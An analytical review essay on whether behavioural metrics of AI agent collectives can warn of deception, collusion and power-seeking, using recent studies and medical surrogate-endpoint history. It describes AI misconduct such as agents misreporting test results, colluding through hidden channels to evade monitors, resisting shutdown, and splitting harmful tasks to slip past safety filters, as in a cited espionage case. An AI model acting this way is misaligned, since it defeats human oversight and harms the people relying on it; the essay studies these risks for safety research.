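# Do behavioural metrics of AI collectives predict deception, collusion and power-seeking?

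## AI collectives, behavioural metrics and safety-relevant behaviour

An AI collective is two or more AI agents whose outputs influence one another, either directly, through messages, or through a shared environment. An agent here is a program that gives a language model a task and lets it take actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Researchers have begun to measure collectives as wholes using group metrics, which are numbers computed from the group's observable behaviour or from how its members respond to one another. They do this partly in the hope that the metrics will give warning of dangerous behaviour, especially deception, collusion and power-seeking, but it is not yet settled whether they do.

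AI agents often work together in a shared code repository, which stores a software project's files. When a developer asks an agent for a change, the agent prepares a pull request, a proposed edit that waits for review. A colleague's agent may be working on the same files at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on 33,596 pull requests from agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. That figure measures overlap in time, not conflicting edits, but it suggests that many coding agents already work alongside others.

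Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and works like Reddit, is at the other end of the scale. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports 184,909 active agents, about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments in the site's first eight months. It is unclear how autonomous these agents were. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, and that the site could not check whether an agent was acting by itself.

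Moltbook also provides a first example of a group metric. On Reddit, a post's upvotes grow roughly in proportion to its number of comments, but on Moltbook they grow more slowly, in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tried several ways to explain the difference away, and none worked. The pattern therefore looks real, but it has no evident bearing on whether the agents are dangerous.

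### Four families of group metric

Most of the relevant metrics measure agreement, influence, coordination or stability. These categories are rough, and some metrics could fit in two.

Agreement is the simplest behavioural metric. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies et al., 2026) put 48 agents in a network and asked each whether a medical statement was correct, incorrect or neither (one statement was that terbutaline is indicated for asthma). Each agent then saw a summary of its neighbours' answers and answered again, for ten rounds. The consensus rate is the share of agents that give the most common answer, so if 36 of the 48 say "correct", it is 0.75.

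This measure of consensus is easy to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into it. In the plainest of the four scenarios, all 48 agents ran the same model with the same instructions, so they agreed completely before any agent had seen another's answer, and no persuasion was involved. Agreement also doesn't mean the agents are right. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents, and those built on four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims.

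Influence metrics measure which agents sway which others. Savcisens and colleagues calculate how far an agent's neighbours shift in the same direction in the round after it changes its belief, minus how far randomly chosen agents do. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates influence more starkly, using groups of 24 agents playing a naming game. Eight agents ran Claude Opus, eight Sonnet and eight Haiku (Anthropic's models in descending order of strength). Each agent's memory started out filled with a meaningless five-letter label, which was different for each model. Agents met in random pairs, and one spoke a label that the other added to its memory, until the population settled on a single label.

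The strongest model's label won most often in all seven model families tested. With only two Claude models, the stronger one's label won 81% of trials, against the 50% expected by chance. No label was correct, so the stronger model cannot have won by being right. The instructions also mentioned no reward and no goal of agreement. An agent can evidently score high on influence without knowledge or anything like ambition, which matters when judging whether influence predicts power-seeking.

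Coordination metrics measure whether agents' contributions complement, duplicate or break one another. One example is the share of work that repeats a teammate's task. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, cut that share from 78% to 0% by giving coding agents a shared log of who was doing what.

Another way to measure coordination is to compare a pair of agents with one agent that does both jobs. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 155 pairs of programming requests. In the "contradictory" pairs, both requests need changes to the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while another wants the option of descending order, and each agent rewrites the same line to suit only its own request. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests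 satisfied both in 62% of cases, while two such agents, each unaware of the other, did so in 16%. In the "complementary" pairs, where two separate pieces of work have to fit together, the single agent succeeded in 86% of cases and the two agents in 57%. Telling an agent that it had a peer did not help significantly, and letting the agents message each other recovered only a small part of the loss.

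*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded on 25% of tasks, around 50% below the success rate of one agent working alone. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) shows on constructed tasks that two edits can merge without a textual conflict and still fail together, so a coordination score that counted only merge conflicts would miss these failures.

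Finally, stability is how fast and how fully a group recovers from a disturbance. For example, one could remove an agent from a team of ten and count the rounds until output returns to its old level. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares groups of people with groups of language-model agents under increasingly severe disruptions. The human groups were more resilient throughout. Without communication, the agents' resilience fell sharply as conditions worsened, but being able to communicate improved it.

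In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose a related measure, the time an error takes to reach half the agents, but the paper is conceptual and leaves experiments to future work. Stability is not always good, because a group that recovers quickly from losing a member by accident may recover just as quickly when a human operator removes one on purpose.

### Deception, collusion and power-seeking as conduct

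Safety-relevant behaviour is conduct that could cause serious harm or defeat human oversight. The usual terms for it, such as "deception" and "collusion", suggest inner states. Observers cannot read intentions from a message log, so a usable definition has to rest on what they can check.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define deception as "taking actions designed to mislead others". Whether an action was "designed" to mislead is hard to establish. A scorer with access to the logs can establish a narrower fact, that an agent told another agent or a person something that contradicted information it already had, in a setting where the recipient was likely to act on it. This standard covers an agent that reports passing tests just after its own log recorded failures, but not one that is simply wrong. Khatua and colleagues saw agents break explicit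 promises and make claims about their code that their partners could not verify, and classed all this as failure to coordinate. A looser definition of deception would have included much of this behaviour.

Collusion has no universal definition, as Hammond and colleagues concede. In general it means secretive cooperation between some parties that disadvantages others, and they use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their example is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. Anyone can look up the prices a program charged, even though it may make no sense to ask whether it intended to collude. Collusion can be observed when agents that ought to compete, or to check one another, act jointly in a way that harms a third party. Somebody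 has to specify beforehand which agents those are, because the logs alone are not enough to identify them.

Power-seeking is the vaguest of these terms. Hammond and colleagues list it among the goals that groups of advanced agents might develop, but don't define it. In terms of behaviour, an agent or group can reasonably be said to seek power when it acquires access, resources or control beyond what its task requires, or obstructs attempts to take them away. The strongest model in the naming game influenced the others but did neither of these things.

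Some researchers already measure group behaviour and safety-relevant behaviour in the same experiment. *Human Values Matter* (2026) tracks simulated communities of agents with group metrics, such as the frequency of cooperation minus the frequency of betrayal, and separately uses a language-model judge to detect power-seeking, deception and self-preservation. The judge's verdicts are also measurements and can be wrong.

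For any such behaviour, what a system can do is also distinct from what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a propensity as a systematic tendency in behaviour, such as risk aversion. A model can easily have a capability without tending to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to help somebody build a bioweapon but refuses to do so.

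*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that estimating the likelihood of harm requires both. The methods are still weak, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

Group metrics tend to blur the distinction between the ability to coordinate and the tendency to do so. When the paired coding agents studied by Mediratta and colleagues failed, they had often discussed the right subject but read messages late or not at all, or had agreed on a design and then not followed it. The joint success rate cannot show whether such agents are unable to coordinate or only weakly inclined to. A rise in the score would be ambiguous in the same way.

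### Why testing agents one at a time may not be enough

Most safety testing examines one system at a time. The standard statement of why this may fall short is the 2025 taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues, who distinguish three ways a group can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act compatibly. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate where all could have gained. In collusion, agents cooperate where people did not want them to. Deception appears at a lower level of the taxonomy, as something that unequal information encourages. Hammond and colleagues place power-seeking under emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack, and describe their discussion of it as speculative. They knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk, though they were writing before the agent swarms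 of 2026.

In a small experiment on miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and Indian drivers pull over to the left. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each driver was following a sound rule. They also describe a study by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker split a request for vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the combination succeeded 43% of the time.

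These cases count against single-agent tests that record only whether each agent passes, but they do not rule out more detailed ones. A tester who had noted which way each driver pulled over, and not just whether it did, could have predicted the blocked road without testing the two together. A prediction of group behaviour from tests of one agent alone is a single-agent baseline, and finding out how good such baselines can get will take experiments. Savcisens and colleagues report results that offer some encouragement. Their simple statistical model, which used only an agent's current belief and the mix of beliefs in the population, closely reproduced the course of consensus in every scenario. But they fitted the model to agents already interacting in groups, so its success is not yet evidence that testing agents alone would have been enough.

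A group metric is hard to use as a warning sign under this taxonomy, because miscoordination is a shortage of coordination while collusion is coordination where it is unwanted. The same rise in a score could therefore be good news about the first and bad news about the second. Suppose that a new model doubles the success rate of paired coding agents on contradictory requests, from 16% to 32%. Their users would welcome this, but a company that relies on one of those agents to review the other's work might not, since Hammond and colleagues note that many oversight schemes depend on the overseer and the overseen not cooperating. The improvement might also come from a shared log and leave the agents' willingness to cover for one another unchanged. What evidence would show whether a doubled coordination score is a reason to worry?

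## Why the value of measuring first depends on a link to safety

Nobody yet knows whether a doubled coordination score is a reason to worry, but some researchers and funders want to build reliable metrics of collective behaviour before knowing which of them matter for safety. Few people defend this measurement-first approach in a pure form, though a joint funding call and a research manifesto, both from 2026, come close. Both are based on the assumption that better measurement will make AI collectives safer.

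### What the advocates propose

On June 11, 2026, a group of funders announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists them as Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity) and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* confirms the sum and the partners. Each grant can be up to $300,000 in the lower tier or $1 million in the upper tier. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

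Google DeepMind's stated reason is that new behaviours can emerge suddenly in large groups of agents, and researchers lack the tools to "predict, measure and monitor" these changes. The full call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks for models and metrics that predict how "collective capabilities, volatilities, and other safety-relevant properties" vary with factors such as the group's size, its mix of agents and their tools.

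"Safety-relevant properties" is a broad category. A metric that predicted how many trading agents a market can hold before prices start to swing wildly would fit the request, even if it gave no indication of whether any agent was deceiving another. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, the funders request tests for dangerous conduct under a separate item. These tests would check whether groups of agents resist being shut down, split a harmful task so that each piece gets past a safety filter, set up covert channels, or accumulate resources and influence. Applicants don't have to show that the metrics predict the results.

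The order of its four parts is the closest the call comes to putting measurement first. It starts with realistic test environments, then moves to the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as agent identity, and oversight and control. The funders expect the later work to build on the earlier work, because results in the other areas are hard to compare without realistic and reproducible environments.

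*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more theoretical case. It argues that a taxonomy of group risks can name collusion but cannot identify the conditions that produce it, while observers of a live system see an outcome with many causes mixed together. It proposes "growing" the phenomenon by writing down exact rules for how agents interact, running them, and seeing whether it appears. One precedent it draws on is Thomas Schelling's 1971 work on segregation, in which mild preferences about one's neighbours were enough to produce strongly segregated neighbourhoods.

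In this method, the researcher first chooses a risk, such as collusion or deception, and proposes interaction rules that might be sufficient to produce it. The researcher then tests those rules in a controlled environment, tries out remedies there, and compares the results with data from deployed systems. Because the method as written begins with a risk, it is not really measurement-first.

In the paper's worked case, however, Pierucci and colleagues had agents browse a news feed of 48 items, reshuffled at every visit, and choose which items to endorse. Sometimes the agents could see how many likes each item had. They chose almost exclusively from the first few positions. Visible likes affected their choices only among those top items, and a large number of likes had no more effect than a small one.

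This clean result is useful in practice because it suggests that an attacker who controlled the ranking could steer the attention of a whole population of agents. The manifesto's own method also requires comparing the result with data from deployed agents, but the manifesto doesn't include that comparison. The experiment shows that the method can isolate the cause of one group behaviour, herding, but whether it can do so for deception or power-seeking is still open.

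### The argument and its premises

The argument for measuring first can be set out as follows:

1. Researchers can measure the behaviour of AI collectives reliably.
2. Some of the measurements track safety-relevant behaviour.
3. People who have those measurements can act earlier or better than they could without them.

If all of this is true, measuring collectives now should reduce harm later.

There is good evidence that researchers can measure collectives. Bisconti and colleagues report that test environments already log which agents interact and compute how much their outputs diverge and how central each agent is to the flow of influence. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, records where each message came from, so investigators can later reconstruct what led to what.

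Group metrics can also predict outcomes, though in this example the outcome was success at tasks rather than harm. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, with models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The arrangements were a single agent and four kinds of group, which differed in whether the agents could talk to one another and whether a coordinator directed them. A statistical model that drew on coordination metrics, such as the number of messages per turn and the similarity of the agents' outputs, accounted for about 37% of the variation in performance on data it had not been fitted to. It picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases held back for testing, compared with 20% expected by chance.

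The same experiments show how much a result can depend on how a metric is defined. Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, but 4.4 times when a coordinator checked them. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. Dividing the group's failure rate by the single agent's gives an amplification of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Both measures are legitimate, but the larger figure does not mean that groups fail 17 times as often.

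The premise about action is also plausible. The funding call mentions circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents may act as ways to calm a volatile network. Pierucci and colleagues point out that developers choose the rules of interaction, including what each agent sees and remembers and who goes first. A developer who knows that one of these rules produces a harmful pattern can change it. Pierucci and colleagues also cite work on price collusion in which instructions not to collude could fail, while enforcement from outside the agents reduced the harmful coordination.

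Measuring first therefore improves safety only if the measurements track safety-relevant behaviour. If a metric is unrelated to harm, then however reliable it is, even an effective remedy guided by it will reach the right cases only by luck.

A real case shows why this link to safety is hard to take for granted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group, GTG-1002, used Anthropic's Claude for a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks, then had other copies of Claude carry them out. A coordination metric applied to these agents might have shown only an efficient team, which honest software projects also have.

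Researchers can also start from the harm and work back to the measurements. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which aims to reduce the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering. It proposes identifying the properties that would make AI systems more likely to contribute to such an outcome, and then designing measurements of them. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the value of measurement likewise depends on understanding how agents' properties cause outcomes. Starting from harm gives the measurements a purpose, but it relies on theories about catastrophes that nobody has observed. If those theories are wrong about which properties matter, the resulting metrics will be no more useful than ones chosen because they were easy to compute.

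### What the link is worth in a simple decision

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a company deploys many groups of agents, 2% of these deployments cause harm, and each harmful deployment loses the company 100 units. The company can pause a deployment for inspection, which costs 5 units and always prevents the harm. If it never pauses, its expected loss is 2% of 100, or 2 units per deployment. Pausing every time would cost 5 units per deployment, so a company with no further information should never pause.

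Now suppose the company has a metric that flags 80% of the harmful deployments and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 deployments, 200 are harmful and the metric catches 160 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only 160 of the 1,140 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

The company should act on this alarm, even though it sounds like a poor one. The 40 harmful deployments it misses account for 4,000 units of loss, and the 1,140 pauses account for another 5,700. The expected loss is therefore 0.97 units per deployment, a fall of more than half.

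A metric that flags the same share of deployments, 11.4%, at random catches only about 23 of the 200 harmful ones. The pauses cost as much as before but prevent very little harm, so the company is worse off than with no metric.

| Policy | Loss from remaining harm | Cost of pauses | Expected loss per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Always pause | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
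| Pause when the informative metric flags | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Pause the same share at random | 1.77 | 0.57 | 2.34 |

The two metrics could be equally easy to measure, and they raise the same number of alarms. The difference between 0.97 and 2.34 comes entirely from how those alarms relate to the harm.

The relation does not have to be strong. A pause is worthwhile whenever the flagged deployment has more than a 5% chance of causing harm, because a pause loses 5 units and harm loses 100. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the metric would break even if it caught about 26% of the harmful deployments.

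The rarer the harm, the harder it is for a metric to be worth acting on. If only 0.2% of deployments were harmful, about 1.6% of the same metric's alarms would be correct, and acting on them would raise the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.55. More severe harms would make acting on the metric more worthwhile. Since catastrophic behaviour is presumably both very rare and very severe, nobody can settle how good a metric has to be without at least rough estimates of the behaviour's frequency and severity.

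The example also assumes that pausing always prevents the harm. If it worked only half the time, using the informative metric would still reduce the expected loss, but only to 1.77, compared with 2.00 for doing nothing.

### Reasons to measure without a demonstrated link

Defenders of measuring first can reply that science often works this way. People built thermometers in the seventeenth century, before anyone had clearly distinguished heat from temperature. Joseph Black used thermometers to draw that distinction around 1760, when he found that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Doctors did not routinely take temperatures until the second half of the nineteenth century. If the early instrument makers had first needed to prove a medical benefit, doctors might have had no thermometers to use.

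Random error in a metric weakens its measured correlation with anything else. If half of the variation in a metric's readings is random error, a true correlation of 0.6 with some harmful behaviour will appear as about 0.42, even if the researcher measures the behaviour perfectly. A small experiment could easily miss the weaker correlation. Researchers who want to test whether a metric tracks deception therefore have good reason to make the metric reliable first.

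The funders accept at least part of this defence. According to the selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a project can have impact either by advancing scientific understanding relevant to the call or by improving people's ability to evaluate and control the risks. The smaller grants are meant partly for exploratory research.

The comparison with thermometry favours group metrics, however, because people remember the instruments that turned out to be useful. Nineteenth-century researchers also measured skulls with great care and learned nothing useful about character. Thermometers also took about two centuries to come into clinical use, whereas companies are deploying AI collectives now. The history of science is a good argument for paying researchers to develop group metrics, but a much weaker one for using those metrics to decide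 which systems to deploy, and the losses in the worked example come from those deployment decisions.

Another defence is that group metrics can make AI collectives more reliable, whether or not they reveal anything about deception. Some group metrics also measure a harm directly. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies agents that draw on a limited shared resource, with electricity grids, network bandwidth and cloud computing as the intended applications. It measures how often the agents overload the system and how severely. Overloading a grid is itself harmful, so these metrics don't need separate evidence linking them to harm.

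Kim and colleagues measured how the arrangement of agents affects performance in more ordinary work. On a test of financial analysis, replacing a single agent with a coordinator and a team of agents raised the score from 0.349 to 0.631. On a test of planning in Minecraft, using several independent agents instead of one cut the score from 0.568 to 0.170. A business choosing between these arrangements would want to know in advance which would work better, and in some businesses fewer failures would also mean fewer people hurt.

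This second defence seems right to me as far as it goes.

It supports measuring how collectives fail at their work, which many developers have a commercial reason to do anyway. But it gives no grounds to expect those measurements to warn of deception or power-seeking.

### False reassurance and more capable swarms

A metric with no link to harm can do damage even when it raises no alarm, because a good reading may make people less careful. In the worked example, a deployment has a 2% chance of causing harm before anything is measured. That chance falls to about 0.45% if the informative metric does not flag the deployment, but stays at 2% if the random metric does not flag it.

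Suppose the company gives unflagged groups wider permissions, and this doubles their rate of harm. With the informative metric, the expected loss rises from 0.97 to 1.37, which is still lower than with no metric. With the random metric, it rises from 2.34 to 4.11, about twice the loss of a company that measured nothing and kept its permissions tight.

A metric that works today can also mislead later. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a monitor may label a group's behaviour correctly but explain the internal mechanisms behind it poorly. If agents built on this year's models agree by copying one another, and those built on next year's models agree in some other way, the same consensus rate could correspond to a different level of danger.

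Collusion is a particular problem because the parties usually try to hide it. Agents that concealed their messages in innocent-looking text might score low on visible coordination when they were coordinating most. The funding call asks for methods to detect such hidden communication, but a low score on an ordinary coordination metric would not rule it out.

A different worry is that coordination metrics will mainly help people to build more capable swarms. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a metric with exactly this purpose. Their "collaboration gain" is the performance of a group divided by the best performance of a single agent with the same total resources:

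Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Here Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the single agent's. A gain above 1 means that working together achieved something extra computing power alone would not have. Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents similar computing budgets, so their scores can roughly illustrate the gain. It would be about 1.8 for the coordinated team on the financial test and about 0.3 for the independent agents on the planning test.

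Fan and colleagues want designers to keep the features that reliably produce a gain above 1 and discard the rest. This is sensible engineering, but the formula does not distinguish harmful tasks from useful ones. A group that became better at finding security holes would show a higher gain whether it repaired them or exploited them. If metrics like this spread faster than ways of controlling groups, measuring first could leave people less safe.

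The funders recognise this problem, and their call excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, individually or together, without a clear safety motivation. It also excludes projects whose main product is a better-performing system with a safety analysis added afterwards. But these exclusions apply only to work they fund, and once a metric is published, anyone can use it to tune a swarm.

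Developers already have a strong incentive to find out whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent, so publishing another metric of task performance may speed them up only slightly. For the same reason, the case for spending safety funding on such a metric is weak unless someone can show that it also tracks dangerous conduct.

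## What would count as showing the link

A link between a group metric and dangerous conduct can take four forms, and each justifies a different decision. The weakest is association, which means that among groups already studied, those with high readings tend to cause more harm. Prediction is more demanding because researchers must fix the metric and the forecasting rule before applying them to new groups. Causal mediation means that changing what the metric measures changes the harm. For example, if restricting agents' messages reduces collusion because it reduces coordination, coordination mediates the effect. Transfer means that a link found with some models, tasks and group sizes also holds with others.

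| Form of link | What researchers must show | Decision it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Readings and harm go together in groups already studied | Which metrics to study further, and which logs to read first |
| Prediction of unseen cases | A rule fixed in advance forecasts harm in new groups | Inspecting or pausing the groups that the metric flags |
| Causal mediation | Changing the measured behaviour changes the harm | Redesigning how agents interact in order to move the metric |
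| Transfer | The link survives a change of model, task or group size | Using the metric in rules for new systems without repeating the study |

A link can be strong in one of these ways and weak in another. A falling barometer predicts storms, but pushing its needle back up doesn't prevent them. Likewise, the alarm that was right only 14% of the time was worth acting on whether or not the behaviour it measured caused any harm.

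Carroll (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecasts how often a single model will misbehave in use and compares the forecast with what happens after release. The forecasts were informative and beat baselines built from adversarially selected user data. A group metric could be tested the same way.

Transfer can fail after a seemingly small change. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that a safety intervention on groups of language-model agents, tested in 16 languages, had the opposite effect in some of them. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) therefore recommends tying each safety claim to the level at which researchers collected the evidence.

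### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Medicine has long used surrogates, measures that stand in for outcomes that are rarer, slower or harder to observe. Blood pressure is a successful one. Trials have shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, although it brings a patient no immediate benefit. Ellenberg explains in *Surrogate endpoints* (1993) that the makers of a new blood pressure drug therefore need only show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

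Extra heartbeats looked like an equally good surrogate. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it was reasonable to hope that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this in patients with at least six extra beats an hour. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), patients first tried the drugs, which suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them. The researchers then randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo, so the main trial compared survival only among people whose surrogate had already responded to treatment.

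The researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups.

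*Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes another case like CAST, in which a drug for severe sepsis helped patients recover from shock within 72 hours but increased the number who died.

Extra heartbeats were associated with sudden death, and doctors could still use them to decide whom to watch closely. The mistake was to assume that removing the beats would remove the danger. A company could make the same mistake with a group metric. Suppose highly coordinated groups of agents collude more often, so the company cuts the agents' messages. If the agents had also been using those messages to catch one another's errors, the coordination score would fall, as intended, while total harm went up.

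*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended CAST's result from people with recent heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions. Evidence that a surrogate fails, like evidence that it works, needs to be shown to apply in a new setting.

### Prentice's criteria and the proportion explained

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In the working form that *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to multiple sclerosis, this becomes four conditions:

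1. The treatment affects the outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. Once the analysis takes account of the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. For a group of agents, it can be written as

P(H | S, Z) = P(H | S)

where H is harm, S is the metric and Z is an intervention such as restricting messages. Anyone who knows a group's coordination score should learn nothing more about its chance of colluding from being told whether its messages were restricted. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also possible to meet it by accident, since a small experiment may fail to detect an effect that is still there.

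A less strict approach is to estimate how much of the effect passes through the surrogate. Suppose that restricting messages cuts the share of groups that collude from 10% to 4%, a fall of 6 percentage points. If restricted and unrestricted groups with the same coordination score still differ by 1.5 points, the score explains the other 4.5 points, or 75% of the effect:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the metric / total effect)

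*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) puts a perfect surrogate at 100% and one that plays no part in the effect at 0%, but warns that the proportion is hard to estimate. One difficulty is that it can fall outside this range. Suppose that lower coordination reduces collusion by 6 points, but the restriction also drives some agents to hidden channels, which adds 2 points. Collusion then falls by 4 points overall, and the formula gives 6/4, or 150%. Causal inference methods can separate these pathways, but only with assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

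### Individual-level and trial-level association

A surrogate can be closely associated with an outcome in individuals and still be useless for choosing treatments. Drugs given before breast cancer surgery sometimes leave no detectable cancer in the tissue that surgeons remove. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, in which those who had this complete response had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44).

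But the treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably extend the time patients lived without a relapse. Across trials, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse-free time (a trial-level R² of 0.03). Another surrogate, disease-free survival after surgery for one type of breast cancer, had a trial-level R² of 0.85 with overall survival.

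Two of Buyse and colleagues' explanations apply directly to AI collectives. First, patients with milder disease do better on both the surrogate and the outcome, whatever treatment they receive. A more capable model might similarly raise both coordination and successful deception, without either causing the other. Second, doctors treat patients more aggressively when the surrogate looks bad, which changes the outcome. If a company supervises its high-scoring groups more closely and prevents harm, a good metric will look useless in its records.

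For a collective, an intervention such as a new model, a limit on messages or an added coordinator corresponds to a trial. Trial-level evidence would compare each intervention's effect on the metric with its effect on harm, across many interventions. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this idea to tests of AI products and proves that individual-level validity, in Prentice's sense, and trial-level validity can each hold without the other. He then tested the approach on 183 interventions from a public archive of online experiments. Both the test scores and the outcomes were precise, but they were so weakly related that, under his decision rule, every intervention still needed a live experiment.

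Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of evidence that puts biological plausibility at the bottom, observed association above it, and randomised trials that measure both surrogate and outcome at the top. The argument that coordinated agents can collude more easily is evidence of the lowest kind until somebody measures both coordination and collusion. Germany's health technology agency rates the evidence for a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.72. Even disease-free survival in the breast cancer analysis falls short, because its interval starts at 0.67.

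In practice, regulators are often less strict. Weir and Taylor cite a review of American cancer drug approvals based on surrogates. For 61% of those approvals, there was no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality. Other evidence suggests that this matters, since trials that used surrogates reported effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than trials that used the final outcomes.

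A validated surrogate can also become a weaker predictor when treatments change. In advanced bowel cancer, the trial-level R² between time to disease worsening and survival was 0.98 when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only second-line treatment. It was 0.46 in a later analysis of a period with more treatments. New AI models arrive much faster than new cancer drugs, so a link shown for one generation of agents needs checking in the next.

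### Construct, discriminant and incremental validity

A metric may also fail to measure what its name suggests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines construct validity as whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is intended to measure, an idea it traces to 1955 work in psychology. A consensus rate has poor construct validity as a measure of persuasion if a group can score 100% without any persuasion, as the 48 identical agents did when they agreed before communicating.

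AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often neglect this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly under half reported no validation. A separate review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), found that 38% of safety benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and that 68% tested only isolated, single-turn exchanges, which cannot reveal much about how agents behave in groups.

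A measure has discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of other things. The best-known study of this in AI safety is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now old. It combined a dozen tests of general ability into a capability score for each model, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

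Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was only 67.5%. A developer could therefore improve its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a larger model, and present this as progress on safety.

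More capable models generally did worse on two tests of how models tend to behave. Higher scores meant safer behaviour on both tests. The correlation between capability and score was −46.1% on the power-seeking measure of MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games, and −66.8% on a test of sycophancy, or repeating the user's preferred answer.

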